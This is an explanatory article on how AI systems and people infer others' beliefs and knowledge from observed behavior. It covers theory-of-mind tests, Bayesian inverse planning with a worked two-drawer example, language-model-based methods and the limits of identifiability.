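# What AI systems can infer about hidden human knowledge from observed behavior

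## What it means to infer knowledge from behavior

Inferring knowledge from behavior means using what a person does to work out their epistemic state, which is what they know, believe (truly or falsely) or perceive at a given moment. People do this constantly, mostly without noticing, and computer systems have begun to do it too. Tutoring software estimates which skills a student has mastered from the student's answers, and a chatbot that explains something at a beginner's level has in effect estimated what its user already understands. Nobody can observe an epistemic state directly, so every estimate rests on observed behavior and on assumptions about how that behavior relates to the state.

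*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) opens with a simple case. A person opens a door, looks in, closes it again and turns round. An observer down the corridor can be nearly sure that she has now seen part of the room. The observer can also guess fairly safely that she had been unsure about something in there, since otherwise she would have had little reason to look. Most people would also conclude, with much less justification, that she hoped to find someone, thought he might be there, and found that he was not. Her movements would look the same if she had wanted an empty meeting room and found it full, or if she had been checking that a child was asleep and found what she expected.

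### Epistemic states, goals and traits

A percept is what a person's senses register, such as an empty chair. A belief is what she takes to be true, such as that her colleague has gone home. If he is in the kitchen, her belief is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) describes the usual view that knowledge requires more than belief: nobody can know what is false, and a lucky guess is not knowledge even when it is true. A man who feels sure for no reason that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if he turns out to be right.

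Philosophers disagree about what turns a true belief into knowledge. Work on AI mostly avoids the dispute by using a weaker notion of knowledge as true belief, which some philosophers also accept. For example, a teacher who asks how many pupils know that Vienna is the capital of Austria wants to know how many would write "Vienna", whatever their reasons. This notion counts some lucky guesses as knowledge.

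An observer can also recognize knowledge that he lacks himself. *Knowledge before belief* (2020), a review of evidence from apes, children, patients and healthy adults, lists this among the features that distinguish the attribution of knowledge from the attribution of belief. The observer in the corridor cannot see into the room, yet he can tell that the woman now knows whether her colleague is there. A computer system in his position could estimate that she has the answer without having it itself, but it would need the facts as well to estimate that she is mistaken.

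Goals and preferences are also mental states, but they differ from beliefs in what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes as direction of fit. A belief ought to match the world and is at fault if it doesn't, whereas the world has to change to match a desire, and someone whose desire goes unmet has made no mistake. Behavior depends on both beliefs and desires. In an example from *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), Alice walks past a Korean and a Lebanese food truck to reach a Mexican one, and onlookers infer that she knows the Mexican truck is there and that she prefers it. Neither inference alone would explain her walk, so an observer who is wrong about what Alice wants will often be wrong about what she knows.

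Inferring traits such as age, income and personality is different from inferring knowledge. Traits are easier to infer and study because they hold for months or years, whatever the person is looking at, and because records or questionnaires cover large numbers of people. A system that correctly guesses from someone's typing that he is sixty has learned little about what he knows. The guess may change the odds that he remembers a given election, since more sixty-year-olds than teenagers do, but this is only a base rate, the share of people in a group who have some property. A base rate is the same for everyone in the group, whether or not they remember the election.

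### Theory of mind and the Sally-Anne test

Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and goals to others and to predict their actions from these. The term goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether a chimpanzee has this ability. They called it a "theory" because mental states can't be observed directly and because attributing them yields predictions. They showed a chimpanzee called Sarah short films of a human actor struggling to reach bananas, then offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah understood both what the actor wanted and what he knew. But they acknowledged that she might have been completing a familiar sequence of events without thinking about anyone's mind. She might also have attributed a purpose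 to the actor and then picked what she would do herself, which doesn't require any idea of what he knows.

A false belief helps separate these possibilities because the correct prediction then differs from what a well-informed observer would do in the same position. The best-known test of this kind is the Sally-Anne test, which Baron-Cohen and colleagues published in 1985. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes a version in which Sally leaves a sandwich on a table and goes out, and Anne moves it under the couch. The person taking the test must say where Sally will look when she comes back. Someone who answers "on the table" is predicting her action from a belief they know to be false, while someone who tracks only the sandwich will answer "under the couch".

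The Sally-Anne test requires the opposite inference from the door case. The test-taker is told what Sally saw and must work out what she believes and what she will do next. Inferring knowledge from behavior means reasoning from an action back to the belief behind it, so a good score on the test is only indirect evidence of that skill.

### Two routes from behavior to an epistemic state

A program can infer beliefs from behavior by using a forward model, which predicts how a person with given beliefs and goals would act. Baker and colleagues' model assumes that people see whatever is in their line of sight, revise their beliefs sensibly based on what they see, and then take an efficient path toward what they want, given those beliefs. The program tests many combinations of beliefs and goals to find which would make the observed path likely, a method called inverse planning. In their main example,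 a student leaves his office, walks past a Korean food truck to the far side of a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. The scene contains no Mexican truck, but the program and the human observers both inferred that he wanted Mexican food most and wrongly thought the Mexican truck was behind the building.

Bayes' rule can be used to weigh the explanations. Each explanation has a prior, which is how probable it was before the observation, and a likelihood, which is how probable it makes the observed behavior. Multiplying the two, then rescaling so that the results for all the explanations add up to one, gives the posterior, which is how probable each explanation is after the observation. In the door case, "looking for a colleague" and "checking on a sleeping child" make the movements about equally likely, so which explanation is more probable depends mainly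 on the priors. Looking for a colleague has the higher prior in an office at noon, and checking on a child has the higher prior in a nursery at night.

The same reasoning can work from traces when nobody saw the behavior. In *The Signature of All Things*, Pelz, Schulz and Jara-Ettinger showed 35 children, aged roughly four to six, pictures of dressers with different drawers left open after someone searched for an object. The children could match the pictures to what the searcher had known, for example exactly where the object was, roughly where it was, or nothing at all. Much of the information AI systems receive about people, such as log files and finished work, consists of similar traces.

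The other route is to train a program on many examples of behavior, each labeled with what the person knew. The program learns which features of the behavior go with which label, without needing an account of how beliefs cause actions. Baker and colleagues call this approach "cue-based" and their own "model-based". A crude cue would be that people want whatever they reach for. Neural networks can learn far subtler cues, and *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) mentions work in which networks acquired something like theory of mind from records of artificial agents' movements.

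The routes fail in different ways. A forward model needs no labels, but its inferences are only as good as its assumptions. If a program is built to assume sensible planning and people plan badly, it will attribute odd beliefs to them that make their mistakes look reasonable. A learned link avoids that assumption but needs labels, which are scarce for beliefs. It may also rely on a shortcut, a regularity in the training examples that gives right answers regardless of what anyone believes. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) raises this danger for theory-of-mind tasks in particular. Premack and Woodruff expected the difference to show in unfamiliar situations, where a theory still gives predictions but associations do not. The two routes can also be combined. Baker and colleagues suggest that neural networks could learn to approximate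 the slow calculations of inverse planning quickly.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do not fit neatly into either category. Their training text is full of people acting on what they know, with narrators explaining why, so it provides an enormous number of roughly labeled examples. The models may also have formed something like a forward model. Their answers do not show which they rely on. Hu and colleagues compare this problem to the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead passes by touching the dot. An engineer could build a robot that raises its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects red. The robot would pass, but we should not conclude that it recognizes itself. A language model's correct answer to the Sally-Anne question is open to the same doubt.

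One way to test how a system reaches its answers is to pose the same problem in two settings. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, run on OpenAI's GPT-4o in November 2024. In one version, a character chooses between a box beside him and a basket about fifty steps away, each holding fruit that he may or may not like. In the other, he chooses between a movie that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. Every situation in one version has a counterpart in the other. In both, GPT-4o's predictions were closer to those of a simulated human-like reasoner than to those of simpler rules. Yet its predictions about fruit correlated only moderately with its predictions about movies (0.48, where 1 is a perfect match). Its inferences about beliefs correlated more strongly across the two versions (0.78), and its inferences about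 desires hardly at all (0.18). A system using a single forward model should have given nearly the same answers in both versions. However, a fifty-step walk and an 85-minute wait may not deter a person equally, which may explain some of the gap. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, and the figures may not hold for them.

Evidence from inside the networks looks more favorable to the models. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) traces how language models follow what the characters in a story believe. The network stores a reference to a piece of information and uses it to retrieve that information when a question requires it. This mechanism is more systematic than a collection of shortcuts, but it tracks beliefs in a narrated story, which is easier than inferring them from behavior.

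### Standards of success

Whichever route a system takes, someone has to check its estimates against something, and studies differ a good deal in what they use.

Agreement with human observers is the weakest check on claims about real people. Baker and colleagues had good reason to use it, since they wanted to explain how people judge one another. Sixteen volunteers watched a triangle move around a map and rated its beliefs and desires, and the researchers compared their program's ratings with the volunteers'. The triangle had no actual beliefs, but a real person does, and observers can get them wrong. Baker and colleagues warn that people may credit others with more rationality than they have, and a system that matched such observers perfectly would reproduce that error.

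Asking a person what she knows is better than inferring it from her behavior, because she has information that no observer has. But people misjudge their own knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the philosopher Colin Radford's case of Albert, who takes a quiz on English history. Albert thinks he is guessing, but he correctly gives 1603 as the year Queen Elizabeth died and answers many other questions correctly. He would say he doesn't know the date, but his answers suggest that he does, because his record on the other questions makes luck a poor explanation. People also think they know things they don't, which is at least as familiar an error. For example, spectators leave a match early because they "know" their team has lost, and miss the comeback.

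The strongest check compares the estimate with test answers or with knowledge that the experimenters assigned. A test records what people can produce, regardless of what they think they know, although someone guessing among four options will be right about a quarter of the time. To assign knowledge, experimenters might show one participant which of two boxes holds a prize, hide it from another, and see whether a system can tell the two apart by how they act. The experimenters then have ground truth, an independent record of what each person knew, though a participant may have looked away or forgotten. Assigned knowledge also tends to consist of small facts learned minutes earlier, and convictions held for years are much harder to assign.

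Whether a system's action helps people is a separate question from whether it inferred their knowledge correctly. Suppose a passer-by sees the woman turn away from the door, assumes she is looking for a meeting, and tells her that it has moved upstairs. If she was actually looking for a friend who happens to be at that meeting, the inference was wrong but the directions still helped. A correct inference can also fail to help, as when she doesn't know where the meeting is but has no wish to attend. A trial in which people finish a task faster with an assistant is therefore good evidence that the assistant helps, but weak evidence that it estimated their knowledge correctly.

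Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* that a good score on a theory-of-mind test does not guarantee that anyone benefits. They cite one study in which an AI agent's theory-of-mind capability did not significantly affect how well a team of humans and AI performed. In another study they cite, GPT-4 correctly answered about 90% of questions about theory of mind, but only about half of the questions about how the characters would behave.

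### Why a baseline is needed

A system's accuracy means little until it is compared with a baseline, which is the accuracy of a simple method. In a class where nine pupils in ten know the capital of Austria, a program that marks every pupil as knowing it is right 90% of the time without examining anyone. A system must beat that figure before its accuracy is evidence that it can infer what pupils know. In the fruit puzzle, the nearby box is the right prediction in 85% of cases, because crossing the room is rarely worthwhile unless the character thinks the box holds only fruit he dislikes. Muchovej and colleagues therefore included a rule that always predicts the box, and GPT-4o's predictions matched the human-like reasoner better than they matched this rule.

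Less crude baselines are harder to beat. Baker and colleagues compared their program with a formula that used ten adjustable weights to turn the direction of the triangle's movement directly into ratings, without representing mental states. For desires, inverse planning's ratings correlated with those of human observers at 0.91, compared with 0.62 for the formula. For beliefs, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.78 and 0.77, so the belief ratings alone give little reason to prefer the richer model. Baker and colleagues respond that the formula's predictions fell into two clusters while people's judgments varied more finely, and that the formula had to be refitted for each experiment. In their second experiment, where people had to infer the locations of unseen food carts from someone's path, the correlations were 0.91 for inverse planning and 0.61 for the formula.

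The most informative baseline is often the same system run without the behavioral data. A program may correctly estimate that a man does not know what is behind a wall only because the wall blocks his view, and would estimate the same for anyone standing there. If the program is just as accurate when researchers withhold the man's movements, it has inferred nothing from them.

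## Inverse planning: from actions to beliefs by Bayes' rule

Graphics software turns a scene into an image, and people sometimes describe vision as the reverse process. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe proposed the name "inverse planning" by analogy. The calculation has four steps, which are easiest to follow in an example small enough to work out by hand.

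### The two-drawer example

A woman wants a key that is in one of two drawers. The left drawer is one step away. The right drawer is three steps away in the opposite direction, so the drawers are four steps apart. She heads for the right drawer first. What can an observer conclude about her beliefs?

The observer starts by listing hypotheses about what the person believes. She may believe that the key is in the left drawer, that it is in the right one, or that both are equally likely. The example assumes that her goal is known. Otherwise each hypothesis would have to pair a belief with a goal, and two possible goals would double the number of hypotheses to six.

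Next, the observer works out how many steps she would expect each option to take, ignoring the effort of opening a drawer. She can try either drawer first, and if the key isn't there she will walk the four steps to the other one. If she believes the key is on the left, she expects to take 1 step if she tries the left drawer first and 7 if she tries the right drawer first (three there and four back). If she believes it is on the right, she expects to take 5 steps going left first and 3 going right first. If she has no idea, she expects to need the extra four steps half the time, so going left first takes 3 steps on average and going right first takes 5. The key's real location doesn't affect these figures.

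The observer then turns the costs into probabilities. People don't always take the cheapest option, so inverse planning usually assumes softmax choice, under which better options are exponentially more likely:

probability of an option = exp(−β × its cost) ÷ the sum of exp(−β × cost) over all options

The parameter β sets how consistently she picks the best option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at a very high β she almost always takes the option with the lowest cost. With two options, the probability of going right first is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(β × the extra cost of going right first)). We set β to 1. If she believes the key is on the left, the extra cost is 6 and the probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁶) = 0.002. If she believes it is on the right, the extra cost is −2 and the probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻²) = 0.881. If she has no idea where it is, the extra cost is 2 and the probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e²)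 = 0.119.

The last step is to apply Bayes' rule. An observer with no reason to favor any hypothesis gives each a prior of one third, multiplies it by the probability of what she did under that hypothesis, and divides each product by their total, 0.3342.

| Her belief about the key | Cost, left first | Cost, right first | Probability of going right first | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
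| It is on the left | 1 | 7 | 0.002 | 0.0008 | 0.002 |
| It is on the right | 5 | 3 | 0.881 | 0.2936 | 0.879 |
| No idea | 3 | 5 | 0.119 | 0.0397 | 0.119 |

She probably believes the key is on the right. She may instead have no idea where it is, since someone with no idea would occasionally start with the far drawer. Someone sure the key was in the left drawer would almost never do so.

These posteriors depend on the observer's assumptions about β and the prior. If β is 0.5, so that she chooses less consistently, the posterior for "right" falls to 0.70 and the posterior for "no idea" rises to 0.26. The prior matters even more. Suppose eight in ten people who come into this room have no idea where the key is, and the rest divide equally between left and right. Then, after the same action, the posterior is 0.52 for "no idea" and 0.48 for "right".

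In their 2017 food-truck study, Baker and colleagues fitted β to human observers' ratings, which gave 2.5 in one experiment and 1.5 in the other. A β fitted this way measures how consistent observers expect people to be, so a program meant to infer real people's beliefs would need a β fitted to those people's behavior.

### What a second action adds

Suppose the woman has taken one step to the right. She is now two steps from each drawer and can either walk on or turn back. The observer uses the posterior from her first action as the prior for her second, and the rest of the calculation is the same as before.

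From the new position, if she believes the key is on the left, trying the right drawer first costs 6 and trying the left drawer first costs 2. The costs are reversed if she believes it is on the right, and both are 4 if she has no idea. At β = 1, she therefore walks on with probability 0.018 if she believes "left", 0.982 if she believes "right", and 0.5 if she has no idea. If she walks on, the posterior for "right" rises from 0.879 to 0.935 and "no idea" falls to 0.064. If she turns back, the posterior changes much more, with "no idea" rising to 0.765, "right" falling to 0.203, and "left" reaching only 0.031. "No idea" explains turning back better than "left" because someone sure of the left drawer would be very unlikely to have set off to the right.

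Multiplying the probabilities in this way assumes that she makes a new choice at every step. If she is carrying out a plan she chose at the start, her second step follows from the first and adds almost no evidence. An observer who treats each step as a new decision will become too confident.

People seem to wait for a little more evidence than they need. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) had participants play a treasure hunt in which they could accept a small penalty to watch another player, who knew where everything was. Participants watched slightly longer than a program that compared the penalty for each look with its value. The researchers suggest that participants allowed for the chance that the other player's last move was a mistake.

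### Adding perception: the full model

The two-drawer calculation starts from the woman's belief and does not ask where she got it. The 2017 model by Baker and colleagues includes that part. For a single look followed by a single action, it reads:

Pr(B₀, B₁, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

A is the action that the observer sees. S is the situation, meaning where the person stands and how the world around her really is. P is her percept, B₀ is her belief before it, B₁ is her belief after it, and D stands for her desires. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", since the results still need rescaling. Pr(B₀, D, S) is the prior, and the three other factors make up the likelihood:

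- Pr(P | S) covers perception, which extends along her line of sight in every direction.
- Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) covers the change of belief. She too follows Bayes' rule when she combines what she sees with what she thought before.
- Pr(A | B₁, D) covers action. It is the softmax step from the two-drawer example, with a value for each thing she might want and a small cost for each step.

Suppose the left drawer is open and the woman can see that it is empty. Whatever she believed before, she now believes that the key is on the right, and the observer knows this before she moves. If a cabinet blocks her view of the drawer, the observer can infer her belief only from her steps. The model handles both cases, and it can also use her actions to infer where the key is. If she could see into the drawers and the observer could not, her walking right would be evidence that the key is on the right.

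The forward model in this formula is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A POMDP specifies the states the world could be in, the available actions, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, the rewards and penalties, and the chance of each observation in each state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. "Partially observable" means that the person cannot see the whole state, so she has to act on a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state.

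A plan in a POMDP has to cover what she will do after each thing she might see. The "no idea" row of the table is a small example: try one drawer, and cross to the other if it is empty. This kind of planning makes looking valuable when it shortens the expected walk, even though the model has no built-in reward for gaining information. Baker and colleagues describe a wall with a window in it, where their model sometimes has a person go to the window first because a glance takes less effort than walking round.

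Two simplified versions of the model, each missing one part, could not predict what human observers thought the person believed. One assumes that the person already knows where everything is, which turns the POMDP into an ordinary Markov decision process and rules out false beliefs. The other has no penalty for walking, so a detour behind a building no longer suggests that the person hoped to find something there.

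Even the full model cannot explain some paths. Baker and colleagues generated 78 scenes for their first experiment and excluded five from the analysis because the person's path did not fit any rational plan. A program that observes real people will also encounter such paths.

### Making the calculation feasible

Most of the computation goes into planning, because the observer has to plan on the person's behalf under every hypothesis. According to *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), the computation needed to infer a goal exactly grows in proportion to the number of possible goals, the effort spent on each plan and the number of steps observed. Inferring beliefs is harder because a person can hold any mixture of probabilities over the possible states. This leaves infinitely many beliefs to plan from, so solving most POMDPs exactly is infeasible. Baker and colleagues used approximate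 solvers even for their small maps.

One way to reduce the computation is to drop the assumption that people plan everything in advance. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) assumes that a person thinks a limited number of moves ahead, carries out that partial plan, and plans again when it runs out or something unexpected happens. Its program, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, can therefore also plan a limited number of moves at a time. It starts with a set of guesses, each made up of a goal and the beginning of a plan for reaching it. When the person acts, the program gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the action. It extends a guess only when its plan runs out. From time to time, it discards guesses with little weight and copies those with more, and it can bring back a discarded goal that later actions make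 plausible.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the program with a method that computes the best action in every state for every goal in advance. In a maze game with doors, keys, three gems and about 100,000 states, the full method needed 55 minutes of preparation and the program about three seconds. Three quarters of the way through a player's path, the program ranked the right gem first 74% of the time. The full method was right 33% of the time, no better than guessing, because its calculations had not converged. In a taxi game with only 125 states, however, the full method was faster and, at the same point in the path, more accurate (92% against 67%). On paths from five human volunteers in the maze game, the program was right 79% of the time, although it was given no information about how they planned.

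These results are only about goals. The program assumes that the player knows the whole maze, so there are no beliefs to infer. A version that infers beliefs has to include both a goal and a possible state of the world in each guess, which multiplies the number of guesses.

Sampling also helps when the observer sees only one moment, such as a person standing beside a key. There is no action to explain, so the program has to infer how the person got there and where she is going. An earlier method simulated complete walks and threw away those that missed the observed spot. It needed over 300,000 samples per goal in a seven-by-seven grid. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, start from the observed spot and trace likely paths backwards and forwards from it, as graphics software traces rays of light back from the camera. Ten samples per goal gave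 results of similar quality. The method assumes that an observer is equally likely to catch the person at any point along her path.

Real people also have more possible goals than anyone can list as hypotheses. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* describes a program that proposes goals based on the scene. In a game where a player stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, for example, the program proposes "pink" when it sees the player put "i" on "n". It then uses inverse planning to test that proposal against the player's other moves, but it never tests goals it has no reason to propose from the scene.

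### Telling mistakes from ignorance

Softmax choice allows for slips, such as a step in the wrong direction, and treats each one as independent. A long run of poor moves is therefore extremely improbable under this model, so a program that includes false beliefs among its hypotheses will tend to attribute one to the person. But people who know all the relevant facts also make long runs of poor moves when they fail to think ahead.

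Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, tested this with goals. In one maze, a player wants a red gem behind two locked doors. He uses his key on the first door without collecting the other keys and gets stuck at the second. Human observers recognized that he wanted the red gem as soon as he opened the first door, even though they could see that he would never reach it. A program that assumed softmax choice and perfect planning instead lowered the probability that he wanted the red gem, since no route now led to it, and raised the probability that he wanted a yellow gem that needed no key. The inferences of a program that assumed limited planning closely matched those of the human observers.

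Their model separates three sources of error. The player may briefly confuse his goal with a similar one, as when someone spelling "pear" stacks "paer". He may plan too short a distance ahead, or he may make a slip in carrying out a good plan. How long an error lasts helps to distinguish these sources. Someone who takes one step out of the house and goes back for her keys may have made a slip, but if she gets as far as the bus stop, she probably didn't think of the keys when she left. Because of its extra flexibility, the model matched human judgments slightly less well than simpler models that allowed only for slips, on paths where slips were the only errors.

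Alanqary and colleagues assume that the player and the observer share the same picture of the maze, so their program never has to distinguish poor planning from a false belief. A program that infers epistemic states must do so, because the player may have planned poorly and overlooked the need for another key, or he may have falsely believed that there was only one door.

Evans (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, combined false beliefs with hyperbolic discounting, which leads people to overvalue immediate rewards and abandon their own earlier plans. Economists also work back from choices, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews how their work connects with inverse planning. It describes models of "rational inattention", which estimate a person's preferences together with the effort it takes to find something out.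 Under such a model, a person who never opens a drawer may think the contents are not worth the effort of looking.

### Inferring a mistaken picture of how the world works

Besides beliefs about where the key is now, people have beliefs about how things generally behave, such as how often somebody moves the key. These can lead to a series of false beliefs about particular moments. A woman who thinks the key never moves will keep going to the drawer where she last saw it, even after somebody has moved it.

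Inverse rational control is a method that estimates such beliefs by assuming that a person acts rationally given her own picture of the world, which may be wrong, and searching for the picture that best explains her behavior. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) demonstrated it in *Inverse Rational Control* with a simulated animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and a color on each box is an unreliable hint about whether it contains food. The animal can walk between the boxes, press a button to open one, or rest.

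The researchers gave the simulated animal wrong assumptions. For example, food appeared in the first box with a probability of 0.15 per time step, but the animal assumed 0.2. Each button press subtracted 0.3 from the animal's reward and each move subtracted 0.2, where a piece of food was worth 1. The method had to recover both the assumptions and these penalties from what the animal did and saw.

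It did this by expectation-maximization. The program starts with a rough guess at the animal's assumptions and costs, and uses it to work out what the animal probably believed about each box at every moment. It then adjusts the assumptions and costs to make the observed actions more probable given those beliefs, and repeats both steps until nothing improves. The result may be only the best explanation close to the first guess, not the best overall.

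After 5,000 time steps, the estimated beliefs closely followed the animal's true beliefs. The method slightly overestimated how often the animal assumed food appeared and slightly underestimated how often it assumed food disappeared. It also overestimated the animal's penalty for pressing the button, which offset these errors. A second simulated animal with the estimated settings behaved almost exactly like the first. Wu and colleagues say more data would reduce the errors.

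This was a favorable test, because the animal was built on the same kind of POMDP the method assumes. The method also assumes that the animal understands the structure of the task and is wrong only about its numerical values, and that the observer sees everything the animal sees. Wu and colleagues point out that the method could also detect some structural errors, such as a superstition that the two boxes are connected, if someone includes the superstition among the possibilities it considers.

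### Language models as parts of the model

Every method so far requires a person to write down the possible states, beliefs and actions. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) makes this easier with memo, a programming language in which a few lines describe who chooses what and who observes it. In one example, Ali picks a bar by weighing its quality against its distance from his office. Zoe meets him there, infers that he probably works nearby, and uses this to guess where he will go the next day. But a programmer still has to list the bars and offices. Large language models can do some of this work, and recent systems differ in how much of it they give to the model.

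In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) use a language model only to translate sentences about belief into epistemic logic, a formal notation with an operator for "believes". An observer watches a player cross a maze with closed boxes, some of which contain keys, and considers a sentence such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1". After the language model translates the sentence, ordinary inverse planning computes its probability. The program lists every combination of a goal and an arrangement of keys, gives each a weight, and multiplies the weight by the softmax probability of each move the player makes. The probability of the sentence is the share of the total weight that belongs to arrangements in which box 1 holds a red key. If the player needs a blue key and walks past box 1, the arrangements with a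 blue key in box 1 lose most of their weight.

The program assumes that the player knows everything and sees correctly, so it equates the player's beliefs with the real arrangement of keys and cannot attribute a false belief. Its answers also depend on the prior. "A red key in box 1 or box 2" is true in more arrangements than "a red key in box 1", so if all arrangements are equally likely, the longer sentence starts with a higher probability. The program matched human ratings better when every sentence started at 50%.

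Language models can also help interpret what people say. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) describes a system called CLIPS, in which a language model estimates how likely a person would be to give a particular instruction under each plan she might have. CLIPS multiplies this estimate by the likelihood of her actions under the same plan, so an ambiguous request and an ambiguous movement can clarify each other.

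Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, hand over nearly everything. Their system answers questions about stories, using GPT-4o for each part of the calculation:

1. The language model extracts the visible facts and actions from the story and identifies what the question asks about.
2. It proposes a minimal set of hidden variables, such as an observation and a belief, starting with only the last moment of the story.
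3. It suggests a few possible values for each variable, and the system discards the ones that do not fit.
4. It estimates every probability that the formula needs, such as how likely the action is given a certain belief and goal. The system multiplies these and normalizes.
5. If the answer is too uncertain, the system adds the variable that helps most. If no variable helps enough, it goes back one more moment in the story.

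The system uses a score to decide when to stop adding variables and earlier moments to its model. The score is the negative entropy of the answer, a measure of certainty, minus 0.02 for each hidden variable. In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her noticing, and she starts arranging them. The first model leaves out her actions and gives a probability of 0.50 that she believes the roses are fresh. Its score of −0.733 is below the threshold of −0.693, so the system adds her action and her goal. The probability then rises to 0.97, because someone who wants a beautiful bouquet would not use roses she knew were damaged. In another story, Mark opens and closes one cupboard after another and is about to open the microwave. Given the question's premise that he wants a salmon, his last action alone gives a probability of 0.998 that he thinks there is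 one in the microwave, so the system never examines the 22 earlier moments.

The stopping rule depends on how certain the system is, so the system can stop at a wrong answer. The rule is also lenient, since a probability of about two thirds is enough to stop when a question has two possible answers. Zhang and colleagues report that the language model sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses, misjudges probabilities when several hypotheses are similar, or fails to identify a relevant variable. The method also takes a lot of computation, at about 30 calls to the language model per question, although it did much better on their tests than GPT-4o answering directly.

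AutoToM also changes what the method assumes about people. GPT-4o judges how likely someone with a given belief and goal is to act in a given way, without a map, a penalty per step or β. This allows for habits and customs that no planner contains, but nobody can inspect the assumptions as they can with a formula.

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) applies inverse planning to a robot and a person who build something together, each seeing the target from a different side. For each target the person might have in view, a language model generates plausible next moves and compares them with the person's actual moves. This comparison replaces the likelihood in Bayes' rule, so the robot does not have to compute an ideal plan for each target.

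*UserHarness* (2026) gives a language model explicit rules in place of probabilities. People who see a change update their beliefs, people who do not see it keep their old ones, and everyone acts on their beliefs, whether or not they are true. These rules fit the florist and her roses very well. Under another rule, a person who believes she has found what she needs uses it and stops searching, so further searching is a sign that she believes she has not found it. This rule does not account for people who double-check. A man who knows he packed his passport but checks his bag again at the airport would appear to believe he had left it at home.

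## Why the same behavior can fit different states of knowledge

The two-drawer calculation was based on the assumption that the woman wanted the key. Suppose she instead came for a phone charger, which she knows is in the right drawer, and knows nothing about the key. She expects to walk 3 steps if she tries the right drawer first and 5 if she tries the left first (one there and four across). Someone who wants the key and believes it is on the right expects to walk the same distances, so at β = 1 each of them goes right first with probability 0.881.

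If the observer adds the charger to the list and gives all four hypotheses the same prior, "she believes the key is on the right" and "she wants the charger" each end up with a probability of 0.468. The first had a probability of 0.879 before the charger was added. Watching her next step doesn't help distinguish the two, since she would keep walking with a probability of 0.982 under either hypothesis. If the observer initially thought the charger was three times as likely to be the explanation, it remains three times as likely however far she walks.

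An epistemic state is identifiable if the available behavior could in principle single it out. Here it could not. The observer can explain her walk to the drawer by a belief that the key is there or by a desire for the charger, and both explanations predict the same steps, so less noise or more data of the same kind would not help. The explanations differ only in what they predict she will take out of the drawer and where she would go if somebody moved the charger.

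Economists have the same problem with shoppers and investors. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, points out that people's choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a formula for comparing the number of unknowns with the number of quantities that describe behavior. Suppose a person moves among ten situations and has three actions in each. Twenty probabilities describe her behavior completely, two for each situation, since the third follows from them. By the survey's count, 321 numbers describe her preferences, her patience and her beliefs about what each action leads to. Many different combinations of values for those 321 numbers produce the same behavior.

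### Any behavior fits any goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved more generally that any behavior is compatible with any goal, even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. They describe a person as a goal plus a planner, which turns the goal into action and includes the person's biases and errors. Any goal can then be paired with a planner that produces the observed behavior whatever the goal is.

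On its own this is not very surprising, because a result of this kind usually goes away once the observer prefers simple explanations to complicated ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main point is that here it doesn't. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the goal, and they give three absurd pairings that are very short:

- The person has no goal, and her planner always produces the observed behavior. The woman walks right because that is what she does.
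- Her goal is to do exactly what she does, and her planner picks whatever is most rewarding at that moment. She walks right because she likes walking right.
- Her goal is to avoid exactly what she does, and her planner picks whatever is least rewarding. She hates walking right, and she always does the thing she hates most.

None of these pairings contains a belief about the key, so a system that chose the shortest program would not attribute any knowledge or beliefs to her.

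Any pairing that fits the behavior can be used to reproduce it, so no pairing can be much shorter than a description of the behavior. The three above are short because they need hardly anything beyond that description. A realistic pairing needs more, because it has to specify how the person's biases work. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include the size of each such effect. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic pairings are longer but leave this as a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of a "reasonable" pairing. The argument also depends on the programming language used to describe the pairings, because someone could design a language in which the true pairing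 is a single character long.

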